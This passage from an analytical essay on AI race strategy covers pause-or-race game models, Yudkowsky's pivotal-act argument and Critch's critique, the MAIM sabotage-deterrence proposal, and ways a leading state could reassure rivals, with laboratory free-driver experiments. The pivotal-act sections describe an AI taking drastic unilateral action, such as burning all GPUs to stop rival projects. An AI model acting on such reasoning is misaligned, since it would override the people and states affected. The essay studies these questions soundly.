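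- Δ, the front-runner's lead in capability.
- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if it gets nothing.
- C, the cost of losing control of the AI, where a safe win is worth 1.
- σ, technological uncertainty. A higher σ makes the winner harder to predict.
- s, the chance that the winner's system is safe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers.

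Let P be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much racing helps. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

C ≥ (W/(1 − s))(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P) − 1.

If its rival races, it should pause only when

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s))(e^B − 1)(1 − P) − 1.

The following ranges of C come from these formulas, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Front-runner's lead Δ | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Front-runner pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
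|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

So if the states are level and think losing control would be nine times as bad as a safe win would be good, each should pause even if the other races. A smaller prize makes pausing worthwhile in more cases. With W at 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds for level states fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. More uncertainty about who will win has a similar effect, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race. The state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) likewise chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

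The disaster term, C, doesn't cancel here because pausing changes the probability of disaster. When two evenly matched states race, that probability is 15 percent. If one of them pauses, it still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and its system would be safe, so the probability of disaster falls to about 12 percent. If a state that paused had no chance of winning, C would cancel and the result would match Tan's.

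A "pause" in this model is also less strict than a true moratorium, because both states keep working with maximum safety and one of them still wins the prize. Suppose instead that neither state built anything, that this outcome was worth 0 to each, and that a cheating state was sure to win. By the forum post's formula, cheating would then be worthwhile until C reached 5.67, compared with 1.59 under the model's pause.

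Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see C as high, citing opinion polls, open letters by researchers and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. These show concern, but not how governments compare the danger with the prize. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he puts W close to 1.

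### Seeing the other side stop

A state or company that holds back needs to know whether its rival has done the same. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance together until they choose to stop for good. In the model, danger comes only from pushing the technology further, and a disaster would end both firms' profits.

If one firm stops, the other must weigh how fast further progress would raise its profits against the risk of disaster. If its profits would grow at 5 percent a year and the risk is 6 percent a year, it stops too. Knowing this, the first firm can stop. When each firm sees immediately what the other does, neither goes past the point where the two rates are equal, so the shared danger does restrain them.

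If the news travels too slowly, racing forever can become self-sustaining, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be one that never stops. Better monitoring usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can backfire, because each firm may prefer to wait until it sees the other stop.

In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause and resume development. The danger depends on how far the best AI is ahead of safety research, so it persists during a pause until safety research catches up. Suppose racing raises both firms' profits by 20 percent a year, and safety research moves at half the top speed of development. Keeping pace with safety research ("pacing") then lowers profit growth by 10 percentage points, and both firms are better off pacing if racing carries a risk equivalent to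 more than 10 percent a year. They may still fail to coordinate. At low risk only racing is stable, at intermediate risk both racing and pacing are, and at high risk racing is no longer stable. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

### Racers and free drivers

In Tan's model, as in the free-driver model, one actor's decision affects everyone and the actor doesn't bear all the harm. But Tan's two players are identical and would both prefer that neither deployed, whereas Weitzman's countries want different things. A free driver also has no reason to object if someone else acts first, but a player who wants the prize for being first loses it by waiting.

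*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three reasons to hurry: competition for the prize, impatience for the benefits, and the fact that much of the danger falls on others. Ending the competition would leave the other two reasons in place.

One player's optimism can also lead a more cautious player to deploy. In the example with a prize of 50, a player who thinks its system is 90 percent likely to be safe expects to gain 34 by deploying alone, so it will deploy even if everyone else holds back. A more cautious player, who puts the chance of safety at 50 percent whoever deploys, then expects to lose 50 by waiting and 26 by deploying first. It will try to deploy before the optimist does, although it thinks nobody should deploy. Under the unilateralist's curse, the more players there are, the more likely it is that one of them is this optimistic.

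## Strategic analysis: decisive acts, threats of sabotage and reassurance

Most first-mover models let each player choose only between hurrying and holding back. A real government that expects a rival to deploy very powerful AI within a year or two can also accept the deployment, try to agree with the rival beforehand on what the system may do, or try to force the rival to stop.

Most countries would have to accept a unilateral deployment, because they have little leverage over the states that lead in AI. Great powers seldom accept threats to their position calmly, though there are exceptions. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to preserve its monopoly on nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leadership let its own state dissolve in 1991 without a major war.

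An agreement would have to cover the AI's purpose as well as its safety. Hardly anyone gains from a system that its makers cannot control, so the two sides could probably agree on safety tests in principle. Agreeing on purposes would be harder. Few governments would object to a rival's cancer research, but research in fundamental physics might lead to new weapons as well as new sources of energy. Even an AI meant to prevent global catastrophes would worry other states if it had to monitor their laboratories. The AI's owner would also have to convince everyone that it would still honor the agreement after becoming powerful enough to break it.

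Coercion can escalate from sanctions to covert sabotage and military strikes. Iran's nuclear programme has faced all three. Sanctions helped bring about the 2015 agreement that limited the programme, but the United States later withdrew from the agreement and in 2025 bombed Iranian nuclear sites. An earlier cyberattack, which most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed some centrifuges but only delayed the programme.

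How far a rival would go depends partly on whether it expects the AI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for the owner to keep imposing its preferred outcomes on all rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, stress that nobody knows whether AI could provide one. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the owner would have to keep the damage from retaliation below a disastrous level. If the rival had 500 warheads and a surprise attack destroyed 99 percent of them, the remaining five could still destroy five cities. But a government might fear such an advantage and act on that fear even if the advantage was technically impossible.

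### The case for a pivotal act

Some researchers think that whoever first controls such an AI should use the lead to make the world safer. One way to do this would be a pivotal act, a single large action meant to put the world permanently on a safer path. The best-known argument for one comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

In 2022, Yudkowsky argued that the ability to build an AI capable of destroying the world would spread, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. If one project could build such an AI, he expected about five others to be able to do so two years later. Even if the first project built its system safely, that would not help if a less careful one followed. An agreement among the leading developers to hold back would only gain time, because weaker and weaker actors would become able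 to build the same thing. Someone would therefore have to stop the later projects, and Yudkowsky thought only an AI powerful enough to be dangerous itself could do that. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, quotes the conclusion, "There are no pivotal weak acts", and agrees with it, although he is the leading critic of planning pivotal acts.

Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. He uses it to show how much power is required, not as a plan, and he chose something alarming because he thinks any sufficient act would be alarming. Others have suggested gentler acts. For example, an AI might make software copies of fifty human researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than real time, giving them 27 years to work on AI safety for each day in the outside world. A delay of a few years is pivotal only if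 someone can use the extra time to achieve lasting safety.

The appeal of a pivotal act depends on how dangerous the later projects are. Suppose five of them each have an independent 20 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. With these invented numbers, an act that stopped all five would reduce the total risk even if the act itself had a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If each later project's risk were only 2 percent, the same act would raise the total risk from just under 10 percent to 40 percent. People who expect disaster if nobody intervenes will therefore consider acts that look reckless to everyone else.

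A pivotal act is an extreme case of the free-driver problem, because one actor decides how much AI everyone else may have. This application of the free-driver model is an inference. The unilateralist's curse also applies. If five projects could each attempt such an act, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that its AI was safe enough, the chance that at least one made the mistake would be 41 percent.

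### Harm from the intention alone

Critch objects mainly to organisations planning a pivotal act, whether or not they carry it out. Other developers would fear that a company intending to disable everyone's chips might destroy the world by mistake, so they would hurry to carry out their own act first. The company would also need staff willing to violate other people's property and national borders. Its chief executive would have to worry that one of them might steal a copy of the AI and use it against the company for some greater good.

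Critch accepts that humanity may need a large change of direction, but wants many institutions to share the work in what he calls a "pivotal process". His example is an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that can shut down equipment running rogue AI. Different companies and states would design the devices, build them and install them in their own jurisdictions. He expects this to be safer because it would change the world piece by piece, and easier because nobody would seem to be planning to take over, but he does not predict that it will succeed.

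Yudkowsky replied that the process sounded less frightening only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Another commenter asked whether a system based in the United States would fire on a suspected rogue AI in Russia or China. A process shared by many institutions could end in the same coercion as a pivotal act, at least for countries outside it. But participants could inspect the plan, amend it or refuse to carry out their part, which no one can do when a single company acts in secret.

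Defenders of pivotal acts add that a cautious project may avoid causing a disaster itself but still let someone else cause one. They compare this with the early months of the Covid pandemic, when American regulators held back tests that might have been faulty and the shortage did more harm. They also pointed out in 2022 that governments had not even banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, which should be much easier than controlling AI. Their opponents answer that single heroic interventions rarely make complicated systems safe. A nuclear power station depends on many layers of protection, each limiting the damage if another fails, and AI might become safer in the same way.

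Much of the dispute depends on how likely a shared process is to work in time. If it either removes the 67 percent risk completely or does nothing, it is better than the pivotal act with a 40 percent risk when its chance of success is above 40 percent. Critch's objection lowers this threshold a great deal. Suppose that planning the act makes rivals hurry, raising each rival project's chance of catastrophe from 20 to 30 percent, and that the planner has only a 50 percent chance of acting before a government or competitor intervenes. The total risk from planning the act is then 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 83, or about 62 percent. A shared process would need only about an 8 percent chance of success to do better.

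The planner's chance of success may be less than even. Turning a design for new machinery into working equipment takes factories, suppliers and months or years of testing. A company that spent billions of dollars on unexplained equipment would attract attention, and its own government could seize the project. Foreign governments could not seize it, but they might attack it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

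A foreign government could not easily distinguish a pivotal act from an attempt at domination, since both begin with one actor building an AI that can overpower everybody else. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that rivals would act before they knew which it was. Rivals would have reason to sabotage the project whether the state lost control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or kept control, which would give it power over them. The prospect of sabotage should discourage the state from trying to build such an AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

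The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened, whereas MAIM is supposed to stop a rival's project before it succeeds. A state gains nothing by carrying out a nuclear threat and hopes never to do so, but it may prefer to carry out a threat of sabotage even if the rival has obeyed, because sabotage weakens the rival's project. The rival therefore cannot be sure that obeying will protect it.

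Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine a ladder of responses. A state would begin by watching the rival's project and could move on to covert interference, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supply and, at the top, wider hostilities. Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down. They also propose ways to keep the stand-off stable:

- States should make the ladder known in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited response for the start of a war.
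- They should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They should distinguish bids for dominance from ordinary uses of AI, which rivals would leave alone.
- They should gradually open their data centres to inspection.

MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a policy. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney presents the forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops artificial superintelligence (ASI), and will use force to prevent it. The policy could fail even if this forecast came true. If deterrence worked, states would give up their bids for dominance and there would be nothing to attack. A series of attacks on data centres would therefore show that the fear was real but that the threat of attack had not been enough to deter those bids.

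### What a rival can see, and when

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by one of its researchers, compares the proposal with Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI, with member states willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such threats rest on the assumption that there is some level of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt, and that interrupting it there will prevent the development of AI smarter than people.

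It is hard to find a threshold that meets both conditions. States could forbid training runs above a certain amount of computing power. Outsiders could detect the largest data centres, but the rule would catch many harmless projects and would weaken as training became more efficient. If efficiency doubled every year, after three years a permitted run could achieve what had once taken eight times the limit. States could instead forbid letting an AI take over the work of improving itself. That is much closer to what they fear, but it might happen inside an ordinary data centre, and outsiders might not be sure of it until it was too late to act. Yudkowsky's version at least starts from a rule that the parties have agreed on, whereas under MAIM a state may cross a line that its rival never clearly drew.

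In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney reject the idea that mutual sabotage would keep the peace as nuclear deterrence has done. One reason to doubt the parallel is that radar and satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but satellites cannot detect a better training method. Intelligence agencies have made serious mistakes even about large weapons programmes. The United States greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, and Western governments failed to discover the full extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s.

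A state that sabotages its rivals' AI projects might often attack harmless ones. Suppose that one in ten of a rival's large AI projects is a bid for dominance, and that intelligence flags 80 percent of these bids and 20 percent of the harmless projects. Of every 100 projects, it would flag 8 bids and 18 harmless projects, so if the state attacked every flagged project, about 69 percent of its targets would be harmless. If inspections reduced the false alarm rate from 20 percent to 2 percent, that share would fall to about 18 percent. Inspections are therefore essential to MAIM, though a state that fears sabotage may not want to show its rivals where its facilities are.

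Rivals may also have too little time to act. Suppose a project needs 12 months to get from the forbidden step to an AI that could defeat any attack. If rivals need four months to notice and four more to decide and prepare, they have four months to spare. If AI speeds up the research and cuts the 12 months to six, they will be two months too late. They would then have to attack before the project had taken the forbidden step, on weaker evidence, and those running the project would have no chance to obey.

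Sabotage may also only postpone the problem, as it did in Iran. Owners can repair a data centre or move the work elsewhere. If each attack gained six months, a rival would need ten attacks to gain five years. If each attack had a 5 percent chance of starting a major war, the chance that at least one of them would start one is about 40 percent.

A covert attack, near the bottom of the escalation ladder, gives no warning if the victim mistakes the damage for an accident, though the victim then has no reason to retaliate. If the victim discovers the sabotage, it may suspect that every later fault is an attack. A threat has to be clear to deter anyone, but a clear threat makes it harder for either government to back down in public.

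Experts disagree about the likelihood of a preventive attack, one intended to stop a rival from becoming too strong later. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high extreme and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low extreme. If the low estimate is right, war over AI is less likely, but threats of sabotage are also less likely to deter developers, because developers have less reason to believe them.

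*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025) replies to critics of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Capable states would probably threaten sabotage even if nobody had named the practice, they argue, so the sensible course is to stabilise the threats. This is a good answer to people who object that MAIM is dangerous, because if the attacks are coming anyway, it is better to have remote data centres and known limits. It is a weaker answer to people who doubt that sabotage would work, because a state that wants to stop a project may still fail to detect it in time.

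Hendrycks and Khoja also say that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". Patell and Guest object that this treats the lack of trust as fixed, when a leading state might be able to change it.

### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not "trample" other countries, meaning threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They recommend this for the country's own benefit, since a war with another great power would be terrible even for the winner. Although companies build the AI, they focus on the government because foreign officials may see little difference between the two. For example, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power.

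In the paper's simplest game, a rival decides whether to attack the United States before it obtains a decisive strategic advantage. If the rival attacks, both sides bear the costs of war. If it doesn't, the United States gets the advantage and decides whether to trample the rival. The paper uses symbols for the payoffs, but suppose, for illustration, that war costs each side 20 and being trampled costs the rival 100. An aggressive American government would gain 100 by trampling, and a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival does better to attack if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 percent.

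Suppose a rival would attack only if it saw more than a 20 percent chance of the United States gaining the advantage and using it to trample the rival. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, and 40 percent sure that it would then trample the rival, reassurance must cut the 40 percent to 20. But the rival will probably be less certain. If it sees an 80 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and an 80 percent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, the overall danger is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 26 percent, and reassurance need only cut the 40 percent to 31. If the two 80 percent estimates were 70 percent instead, the rival would not attack even without reassurance. Patell and Guest therefore think fairly weak measures could be enough. Reassurance may also not have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

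Spending money would not prove a government's good intentions. In the example, a restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and gain 100 later. Costs that continue whatever the government does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fail as proof for the same reason.

A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise is more useful. If the United States would lose more than 100 in reputation, alliances and trade by trampling, even an aggressive government would refrain. Making the penalty large enough is difficult. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving an enemy, and a state that dominates the world may not need anybody's good opinion. Penalties that look severe today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the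 power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, which is that governments and the people in them change. A rival may believe today's president and still fear the next one, or fear that power will change the current one.

Patell and Guest discuss many possible measures. The United States could begin most of them soon, but the last three in the table depend on technology or political concessions that seem remote.

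| Measure | What a rival could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and regular talks | What officials say, and whether they keep saying it | Whether they would still mean it with far more power |
| Respect for other states' sovereignty in the written rules for AI models | The published rules | Whether the models obey, and whether someone has retrained a copy |
| Chips that prevent certain uses of AI | The chips, once the technology exists | Whether permitted research would still lead to weapons |
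| Officials with a record of restraint | Their past words and actions | How they would change, and who would replace them |
| Strict procedures for the government's own use of AI | The published procedures | Whether secret departments follow them |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | The change in policy | What the programmes contain, which only members of Congress would learn |
| A larger role for Congress in decisions to strike first | The law | Whether a president would find a way round it |
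| AI chips held abroad as a deposit | How many there are and where | Whether the deposit is large enough, and whether the United States could take it back by force |
| Weapons that can only defend | The weapons, if inspectors have close access | Whether anyone can deceive them, and what other weapons exist |
| Automatic loss of important assets after a first strike | The mechanism, if inspectors have close access | Whether it would work, and whether replacements exist outside it |

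Talks are easy to hold, so they prove little on their own, but they let the United States find out whether its other measures are convincing anyone. Written rules for models are also easy to publish, but developers cannot yet make models follow them reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can undo much of the training with little effort. So a rival would have to check the original model and then make sure that nobody had altered it.

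The wording of a rule on consulting Congress could determine whether it covers an automated attack. A failed 2014 bill would have required consultation over combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but such an attack might involve no soldiers and end within a day. Exceptions in the rules on covert action let a president notify only eight congressional leaders, or delay notifying anyone. Patell and Guest suggest fixed deadlines and wider notification, but they warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could alarm rivals, who might conclude that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

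A deposit removes the need for voters or allies to punish a broken promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country where it had little control and use them remotely. If it trampled anyone, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States would never need the chips back, which avoids the risk that it would wait for their return and then attack. A rival could count the chips, but the host would need to act quickly, before the United States could use the AI that threatened the rival to recover them. In the numerical example, the deposit would have to be worth at least 100 to an aggressive government when it decided whether to break its promise, rather than when it made the deposit.

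Weapons that can only be used for defense would give stronger protection if they worked. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack needs a way to detect who attacked whom, and both sides would have reasons to feed it false information. It is easier to build and inspect a weapon that switches itself off over a particular country, because it only has to detect its own location. Either kind would have to make up most of the arsenal, or the United States could attack with the rest.

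The 2015 agreement with Iran is a diplomatic precedent for automatic penalties. If a party complained of serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Patell and Guest imagine a similar mechanism that would disable American data centres, weapons or financial systems after a first strike. The more damage this mechanism would do, the more certain the United States would have to be that no enemy could trigger it with false evidence.

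The most complete reassurance would be an AI that could not help with trampling, or would always refuse to. Rivals would have to verify that the known systems lacked the dangerous ability or inclination. They would also have to verify that no secret system existed, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the United States. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might make discoveries that people could use to build them, or help create a successor that did not refuse. A guarantee that bound every later generation of AI could make mistaken principles permanent.

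Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it very hard to reassure a rival that was certain of both American supremacy and American aggression. In less extreme cases, they think several imperfect measures together might keep the rival from attacking.

### Which measures bring a conflict forward

Whether a frightened rival attacks now or waits depends on what it will be able to do later. The numerical example can be extended to show this, though the extension is not in the paper. Suppose the rival sees a 30 percent chance of being trampled, which would mean a loss of 100. Attacking now would mean a loss of 20. If it waits a year, it will learn for certain what the United States intends, but better defences will have raised the loss from attacking to 60. It would then attack only an aggressive government, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 60, or 18. This is less than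 20, so the rival waits. If it expects to have no way to attack after a year, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 100, or 30, so it attacks now.

A secret plan for a pivotal act is especially dangerous because it gives rivals reason to fear the project and to expect that their chance to stop it will disappear without warning. Critch's shared process reduces this danger because participants learn of each step in time to object. But the process restrains a company or state only if that actor needs the others' help, since one that can do everything itself can still leave.

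MAIM may restrain an actor that believes the threat, knows where the line is and expects its rivals to leave it alone if it stops. An actor that expects to be attacked anyway has no reason to stop. The threat also encourages developers to hide and protect their work, which shortens the time in which sabotage is possible and, as in the example, can lead a rival to attack immediately instead of just threatening to. Inspections help prevent this by reducing false alarms and letting the rival wait for better evidence. Clear lines and remote data centres do more to limit the damage from a conflict than to delay one.

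Most of the reassurance measures address the rival's fears but do little to restrain the leading state. Talks, appointments and published rules may postpone a preventive attack, but a later government could ignore them. Deposits, defensive weapons and automatic penalties would restrain the leading state more firmly, but the United States is least likely to accept them. They are also designed to prevent one state from trampling another. A government could fully keep a promise not to do that and still release, or let one of its companies release, an AI that changed life everywhere without threatening any state's survival.

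Securing a model's weights against theft limits the number of possible free drivers, but Katzke and Futerman pointed out that it also gives a rival state more reason to attack. A developer could reduce this danger by letting inspectors confirm what a project is for without giving them the weights, but the methods for doing so are still immature.

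## Laboratory experiments on overprovision and countermeasures

The theory so far assumes that actors work out what serves their interests and do it. Economists have tested this assumption by paying people to play the free-driver game in a laboratory. Because the experimenters choose the payoffs, these experiments can show how people respond to a free driver's incentives, but not whether governments or AI companies face those incentives.

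### Overprovision

*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiment of this kind, with 144 students at the University of Bologna. To roughly imitate how countries decide, the students played in teams of two that could chat for a minute or two and had to agree on every choice. The instructions referred only to "production" and never mentioned the climate, so the students' opinions about geoengineering could not affect the results.

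In each round, every team received 150 tokens and chose how many units to produce, up to 15. A unit cost 4 tokens. The units from all the teams in a group added up to a single level, G, and each team lost 10 tokens for every unit by which G was above or below its ideal point, which was 2, 6 or 10. A team with ideal point x that produced g units therefore earned

150 − 4g − 10|G − x|.

All teams knew each other's ideal points. A team that still wanted a higher level could spend 4 tokens to gain 10, so it had a reason to keep producing. The teams played ten rounds in pairs and then fifteen in groups of six, with two teams at each ideal point.

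The best level for a group of six teams is 6. The teams start with 900 tokens between them and spend 24 on production. The four teams that want 2 or 10 lose 40 each, which leaves 716. Theory predicts that the two teams that want 10 will raise the level to 10. Production then costs 40, the teams that want 2 lose 80 each, and the teams that want 6 lose 40 each, which leaves 620. The predicted efficiency is 620/716, or 87 percent.

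The students came close to this prediction. The average level was 9.8, and the groups earned 82 percent of the best total. The two keenest teams produced 86 percent of the total, and in 37 percent of rounds they split the work equally. The other teams had no good way to punish these free drivers. Each unit above 10 would have cost the team producing it 14 tokens and each free driver only 10, and the free drivers could have cancelled the effect by producing less.

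A moratorium would have been worse for the group than free driving. If nobody had produced anything, the total would have been 540, or 75 percent of the best. This follows from the numbers the experimenters chose, which made every team want at least some production, so it is not evidence on whether banning a particular AI intervention would be better or worse than letting the keenest developer decide.

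Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, ran a modified version of the experiment with 192 students at the University of Wyoming. The students decided individually, in groups of three with one person at each ideal point, and they met new partners every round so that nobody could build a reputation. The average level was 10.01, so the groups overshot by as much as the theory predicts. But the free drivers, the students who wanted 10, produced only 6.4 units on average. Their two partners, who in theory should have produced nothing, supplied the other 3.6.

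Two variations lowered the level slightly. In one, the three players had unequal budgets, and the level fell to 9.15. Abatayo and colleagues had suspected that inequality would make free driving worse, because the regions that will suffer most from warming are also the poorest. The Wyoming result does not settle this, because players with every ideal point received both large and small budgets, so those with the highest ideal points were no poorer than the rest.

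In the other variation, the level equaled the largest single contribution instead of the sum. This is the closest the experiments come to published model weights. The level was 9.48, and the students who wanted 10 produced 9.1 units, much nearer to the prediction. They no longer had to guess how much the others would add. But their partners still produced, so about 6 of the 15.5 units an average group paid for had no effect on the level.

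### Countermeasures

In half of the Bologna sessions, teams could also produce negative units, at the same 4 tokens each. Theory predicts a clash in which teams that want 10 produce the maximum of 15 each, teams that want 2 produce −15 each, and the teams in the middle bring the level to exactly 6. That level is ideal, but the group spends 264 tokens to reach it instead of 24, which leaves 476 tokens, or 67 percent of the best total.

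The average level was 5.97, almost exactly the best level, yet the groups earned only 34 percent of the best total. The table compares the average payoffs per team with the predictions and with two outcomes, calculated from the payoff formula, that the students did not reach.

| Outcome | Team wanting 2 | Team wanting 6 | Team wanting 10 | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best level, with the middle teams producing | 110 | 138 | 110 | 716 |
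| Nobody produces | 130 | 90 | 50 | 540 |
| No countermeasure, predicted | 70 | 110 | 130 | 620 |
| No countermeasure, actual | 70 | 109 | 115 | 586 |
| Countermeasure, predicted | 50 | 138 | 50 | 476 |
| Countermeasure, actual | 33 | 67 | 23 | About 245 |

Large swings in the level can cause heavy losses even when the average is at the best level, 6. Between 2 and 10, each unit away from 6 hurts four teams and helps two, so the group loses 20 tokens. Outside that range, each further unit hurts all six teams, and the group loses 60. If the level alternates between −4 and 16, it averages 6, but the group loses 440 tokens in every round, more than 60 percent of the best total.

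The real groups behaved similarly. They hit 6 exactly in 4.4 percent of rounds. The level was at or below zero in about 23 percent of rounds and at or above 15 in about 16 percent. The groups lost 44 percent of the best total by missing the best level and 22 percent through escalation, which was about a third less than predicted.

Abatayo and colleagues think the two losses are connected. In the predicted clash, the teams at the extremes always produce as much as they can, which is wasteful but easy to anticipate, so the middle teams know what they have to correct. Many of the real teams held back, probably to avoid escalation, and nobody could tell by how much. Without countermeasures, a team that wanted 2 or 6 did best by producing nothing, as long as it expected the others to bring the level up to its ideal point or beyond. With countermeasures, all six teams had to guess what the other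 five would do. This strategic uncertainty caused larger losses than the escalation the teams were trying to prevent.

The results from the pairs support this explanation. Each side had only one opponent to predict, and misses cost 8 percent of the best total, although the pairs wasted more on escalation than the groups of six did. Practice made the misses smaller but did not eliminate them. Disagreements within teams may have added to the confusion, since they affected 16 percent of rounds in the groups of six with countermeasures and 3 percent in those without.

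The students in Wyoming had the same problem, although only six groups of six played with countermeasures. With equal budgets, their average level was 6.06. Groups with countermeasures earned between 25 and 50 percent of the best total, compared with the 59 to 68 percent that theory predicts, and they too escalated less than predicted. Larger budgets favoured the free driver. Groups reached an average level of 3.6 with 100 tokens each and 7.8 with 200 tokens each, whereas theory predicts 6 in both cases. The level rose mainly because the students who wanted 10 spent more while their opponents hardly changed what they did.

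These results are evidence against the idea that being able to cancel an intervention protects those who dislike it. The Bologna teams that wanted 2 earned 33 tokens a round with a countermeasure and 70 without one. But the students could not sign a treaty, so the experiment tests only half of the theory of Heyen and colleagues. It does not test their claim that the prospect of a clash makes both sides willing to agree, though the table gives that claim some indirect support. Every kind of team would have earned more if nobody had produced anything than it earned in the clash. At the best level, the teams that wanted 2 would have earned nearly as much as with no production, and the other teams would have earned more.

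### Paying the free driver to stop

The teams that suffer from free driving could also pay the free drivers to produce less. *Governing Climate Geoengineering* (Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues, 2023) tested this with another 192 students and compared the results with the earlier groups that had no countermeasure. Lowering the level from 10 to 6 costs each of the two free drivers 40 tokens and saves it 8 in production, so each needs at least 32 to agree. The other four teams gain 40 each, so any two of them together can cover the 64 tokens needed to pay both free drivers, but one alone cannot.

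These numbers create a free-rider problem inside the free-driver problem. If two teams pay 34 tokens each, they gain only 6 each, while the two that pay nothing gain 40, so each of the four would like the others to pay. In a group of six, free driving without any payments therefore remains a stable outcome, as do the better outcomes in which two teams pay.

Ghidoni and colleagues tested two formats for paying other teams to change their production. In the free-form version, any team could offer any other between 1 and 150 tokens to produce more than, less than or exactly a chosen amount. In the structured version, the two keenest teams, the free drivers, could only receive offers. Each of the other teams chose a payment of 34 or 70 tokens and a requested level of 2 or 6, and the payment was made only if both free drivers complied and shared the work equally. The software enforced every deal,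 so no team could take a payment and break its promise.

| Groups of six | Average level | Average total | Share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 9.8 | 586 | 82% |
| Free-form payments | 9.5 | 605 | 85% |
| Structured payments | 8.2 | 633 | 88% |

The gain from free-form payments is too small to distinguish from chance. Groups without payments lost 130 tokens, and structured payments reduced that loss by 46 tokens, or slightly more than a third. Even this estimate comes from comparing only ten groups with six.

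In groups of six, students made at least one offer in 97 percent of rounds in the free-form version and 87 percent in the structured one, but many of the offers were poor. Among pairs, where an offer is easiest to judge, only 28 percent of free-form offers to the keener team would have left it at least as well off as before, compared with 79 percent of structured offers. The keener teams did not always accept offers that would have benefited both sides. They accepted 6 of the 14 free-form ones and 62 of the 77 structured ones. In the free-form groups of six, when two or more teams made offers to the free drivers, they all approached the same one 36 percent of the time, leaving the other with no reason to cut back.

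The structured version differed from the free-form one only in having a shorter menu of offers and a rule that treated the two free drivers as a bloc. The shorter menu seems to explain most of the improvement, because structured payments also worked better than free-form ones among pairs, where there were no blocs. However, the experimenters knew everyone's payoffs and could make sure that the menu contained a deal worth accepting. A mediator between AI developers would have to find out what each developer wanted, and the developers would have reasons to exaggerate.

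Ghidoni and colleagues looked for simpler explanations. The chats contain little sign of confusion, and almost no team discussed fairness or spite, but about a third of the messages in the offer stage dealt with how useless the offers were. The pairs with the most to gain were no better at making good offers, which suggests that small stakes were not the cause, even though a free driver that accepted two structured payments of 34 gained only 2 tokens, worth one euro cent. The free drivers may also have come to feel entitled to their favourite level and wanted more than they should in theory, but the experiment could not test this.

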